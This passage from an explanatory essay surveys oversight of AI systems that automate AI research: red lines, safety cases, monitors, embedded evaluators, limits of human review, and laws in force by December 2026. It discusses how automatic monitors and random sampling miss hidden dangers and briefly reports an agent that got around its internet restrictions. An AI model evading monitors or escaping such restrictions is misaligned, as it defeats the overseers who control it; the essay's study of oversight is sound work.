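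A less drastic idea is to agree on red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. In Beijing in 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line against AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and found that they disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and that even supporters saw problems.

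The first problem is defining the limit. A benchmark score is easy to test but may have little to do with the danger. The term "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but it is hard to measure, and one participant noted that even a compiler, which automatically speeds up other programs, could count as a form of it. It is also unclear what counts as autonomous. At Weco AI, an agent rewrote another agent 99 times, and a person approved the run but not each rewrite.

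Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce red lines. One called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance or authoritarian control. Another objection was that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher still saw an advantage in how crude red lines are, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

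Field and colleagues say in their summary that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, but in their detailed results only five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. The measures included compulsory reports on how far companies have automated AI research and more information about the models that companies use internally. Red lines also depend on this information, because nobody can respond to a crossing they don't know about. Somebody also needs the authority to act on the reports, because reporting alone doesn't stop anything.

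Governments could also require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators of nuclear power and aviation already rely on them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments an AI company could make, including that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, and that the system would behave well even without them.

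This would put the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the system. But before a training run the system doesn't exist, so the company has to predict its abilities. Arguments from inability also get weaker as models improve. Arguments from control are easier to examine, because a reviewer can test the controls in advance. For example, a reviewer of the 2026 cybersecurity tests could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

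### While the system is working

Requiring an agent to ask a person for permission works well for a few important actions, but takes a lot of time when there are many. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the reviews take about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. Reviewing the same number of actions for each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's improvised message board would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

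An automatic monitor could send only the suspicious actions to a person. If it selected one action in a thousand, one person could review the selected actions from all 1,200 agents in about 100 hours. But the person would never see what the monitor missed, so the human check could be no better than the monitor at finding hidden problems.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to test a model before a company uses it internally, or station them in the company to audit or supervise its research. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at power plants. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

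Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and find out who really makes the decisions. METR's November review of Anthropic suggests what they could learn, but also how little the public might hear, since Anthropic removed much of the evidence. An inspector whom the company can overrule or dismiss is much weaker than one who answers to a regulator. The companies' pledges create the weaker kind unless governments add powers of their own.

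The first of Chan and colleagues' three priorities for governments, which includes embedded evaluators, is to find out how far companies have automated AI research. They want standard reports on how much of the research AI systems produce, how quickly the systems are improving, and how a company decides to give them more responsibility. They also want to know how companies divide their spending between human researchers, experiments and AI labour. Those figures would greatly improve rough estimates of whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

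The second priority is to develop ways of slowing or steering one. A government could make further development depend on good monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also prepare procedures with data centres for pausing particular AI research jobs, and require companies to run some tests on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues recognise that such powers are open to abuse. For example, a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except its favourite.

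### Before anyone uses the result

Mathematicians have done the most to write rules for this stage. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose letting only people sign papers and using human-AI interaction cards. They propose the cards partly because only a few experts can judge what is new and important in most results. The cards would let everyone else at least see what people contributed.

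The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published by mathematicians on 2 June 2026, makes similar principles a standard for the whole field. It holds only human authors responsible for correctness and citations, and asks them to disclose the tools they used. It recommends that professional bodies consider requiring a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or outside review before submission, and says that blog posts and press releases should not replace journals. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which had 4,445 signatures by 24 November.

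Disclosure can be quite specific. In the essay *On AI Disclosures*, which calls for journals to require disclosure, Kretschmer (2026) reports that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, and did all the writing himself. A reader learns more from this than from "I used AI", though nobody can easily confirm his account.

None of these rules fits a proof that nobody understands. A group of mathematicians asked colleagues what AI companies should do in that case and received more than 600 replies. Under the resulting recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody fully understands it, the company should release the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken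 and the estimated cost. It should also report how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve. Then it should pay for people to understand the results, and independent institutions should decide how to spend the money.

The group published this on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. OpenAI met only some of these requests. The mathematicians had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, which is how OpenAI had produced the manuscripts.

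Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that twenty-five Fields Medallists had already complained of a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematics. Their statement shows how senior the opposition is, but mathematicians have little power over a company. Journals can reject papers and funders can refuse grants, but OpenAI doesn't need journals or grants. These rules therefore mostly bind academics, who were never the main source of unread proofs.

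### After something goes wrong

Later checks include reporting incidents, retracting results and holding someone responsible. They take little effort because people review only the cases that caused trouble. They work well when people can undo the damage, as when OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts a day after releasing them.

Even in mathematics, though, waiting can cause problems. Leslie Ann Goldberg, the head of computer science at Oxford, warns in *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (The Indian Express) that errors will spread as people build new results on faulty ones. If 2% of published results were wrong and a proof relied on 20 chosen at random, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 33%. If 26% were wrong, it would be more than 99%. Some of these errors wouldn't affect the new proof, but someone would have to find out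 which.

It may be impossible to recall a released microbe or a copied model. Chan and colleagues' third priority is therefore to prepare society before an intelligence explosion starts. They recommend emergency plans, better medical defences against AI-designed pathogens, and AI tools that citizens can use to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. These measures would help even if AI progress stayed at its present pace, so they are easier to justify than a limit on research.

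### A signature is not a judgement

A rule that a person must approve a decision does not ensure that the person thinks about it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If these figures are right, the doctors signed almost all of the rejections without judging the requests themselves. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process.

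People also supervise machines less well when the machines are usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flying task, some with the help of a computer that was reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to point out problems, the students using it missed about 41% of them, compared with 3% for students without it, even though both groups could see the gauges equally well.

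Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. Adding a person to a very accurate system may therefore make its answers worse, because the person will overrule some of the right ones.

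That is a strong argument against using people as a final accuracy check on work that machines do better, but a much weaker one against human oversight generally. A person can refuse to release a correct design for a pathogen, and none of these experiments tested that kind of decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is also surely right that accountability for what AI does gets harder to trace as autonomy grows. Requiring a signature makes somebody accountable and gives them a reason to be careful, though it doesn't give them more time or expertise for the review.

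When there is too much to read, people can check a random sample. This works well for measuring ordinary quality but is nearly useless for catching a single dangerous output. If 5% of a system's outputs are faulty, a person who carefully reads 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one fault, which is enough to show that something is wrong. But if only one of 10,000 outputs is dangerous, the chance that it is among the 50 is 0.5%.

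Reviewers can still make useful judgements if they have only a few to make. A person who can't read every line of an AI-designed genome can decide whether anyone should manufacture it, if they have enough time and can actually say no. Organisations can also test the reviewers. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images and record whether the screeners notice. An AI company could do the same by planting known faults in the work it sends to people, and if reviewers approved most of the faults, that would show their approval was only a formality.

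### The price of keeping people

If human checks took 10% of a project's original time, AI could make the project at most ten times as fast, even if it did everything else instantly. The checks would delay useful work along with dangerous work. If a new drug would save 1,000 lives a month and turns out to be safe, a three-month review will have led to 3,000 preventable deaths.

The limit also gives an advantage to whoever removes the check first. A rival that cut its checks to 5% could move up to twice as fast. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can do the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people "by all means". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors,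 according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Dropping a check doesn't always save time, because somebody may have to fix the resulting problems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Mitchell and colleagues note that a chain of an agent's errors can take a long time to find and fix. A company would gain by keeping a check that took a day and prevented a two-week pause. But much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people, so a company acting in its own interest will still check too little. Fixing that requires rules that also apply to its competitors.

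### What was binding in December 2026

The pauses were voluntary. In September OpenAI went further and stopped other training and testing of its most capable models with tools after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The decision delayed its own work and was probably a good one, but OpenAI also decided which safeguards would be good enough.

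On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

The laws that bind the companies mostly require documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. It explicitly covers risks from models used only inside a company, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties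 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so for them one fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has similar aims but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and it requires the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. It mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. According to its preamble, a model is also exempt from these duties if a company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear whether this exemption covers the most important case, a model that builds the next product, because a lawyer could argue that such a model is essential to that product.

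The AI Act also contains the clearest legal requirement that human overseers use their judgement rather than just sign off. People who oversee a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or in a medical device, must be able to understand its limits, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

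| Measure | Force in December 2026 | Does it reach systems used only inside a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses and pledges | Voluntary | Yes, for as long as the company chooses |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Possibly, through internal controls and auditors |
| California's law | Binding | Yes, through risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York's law | Not yet in effect | Not before January 2027 |
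| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Mostly not |
| EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed | Not aimed at AI research |

Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for AI research inadequately or don't specify which measurements companies must report. California's law, for example, requires a company to tell the state about the catastrophic risks it finds in its internal models, but not what share of its research those models do or how often a person checks that work. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get permission before a training run.
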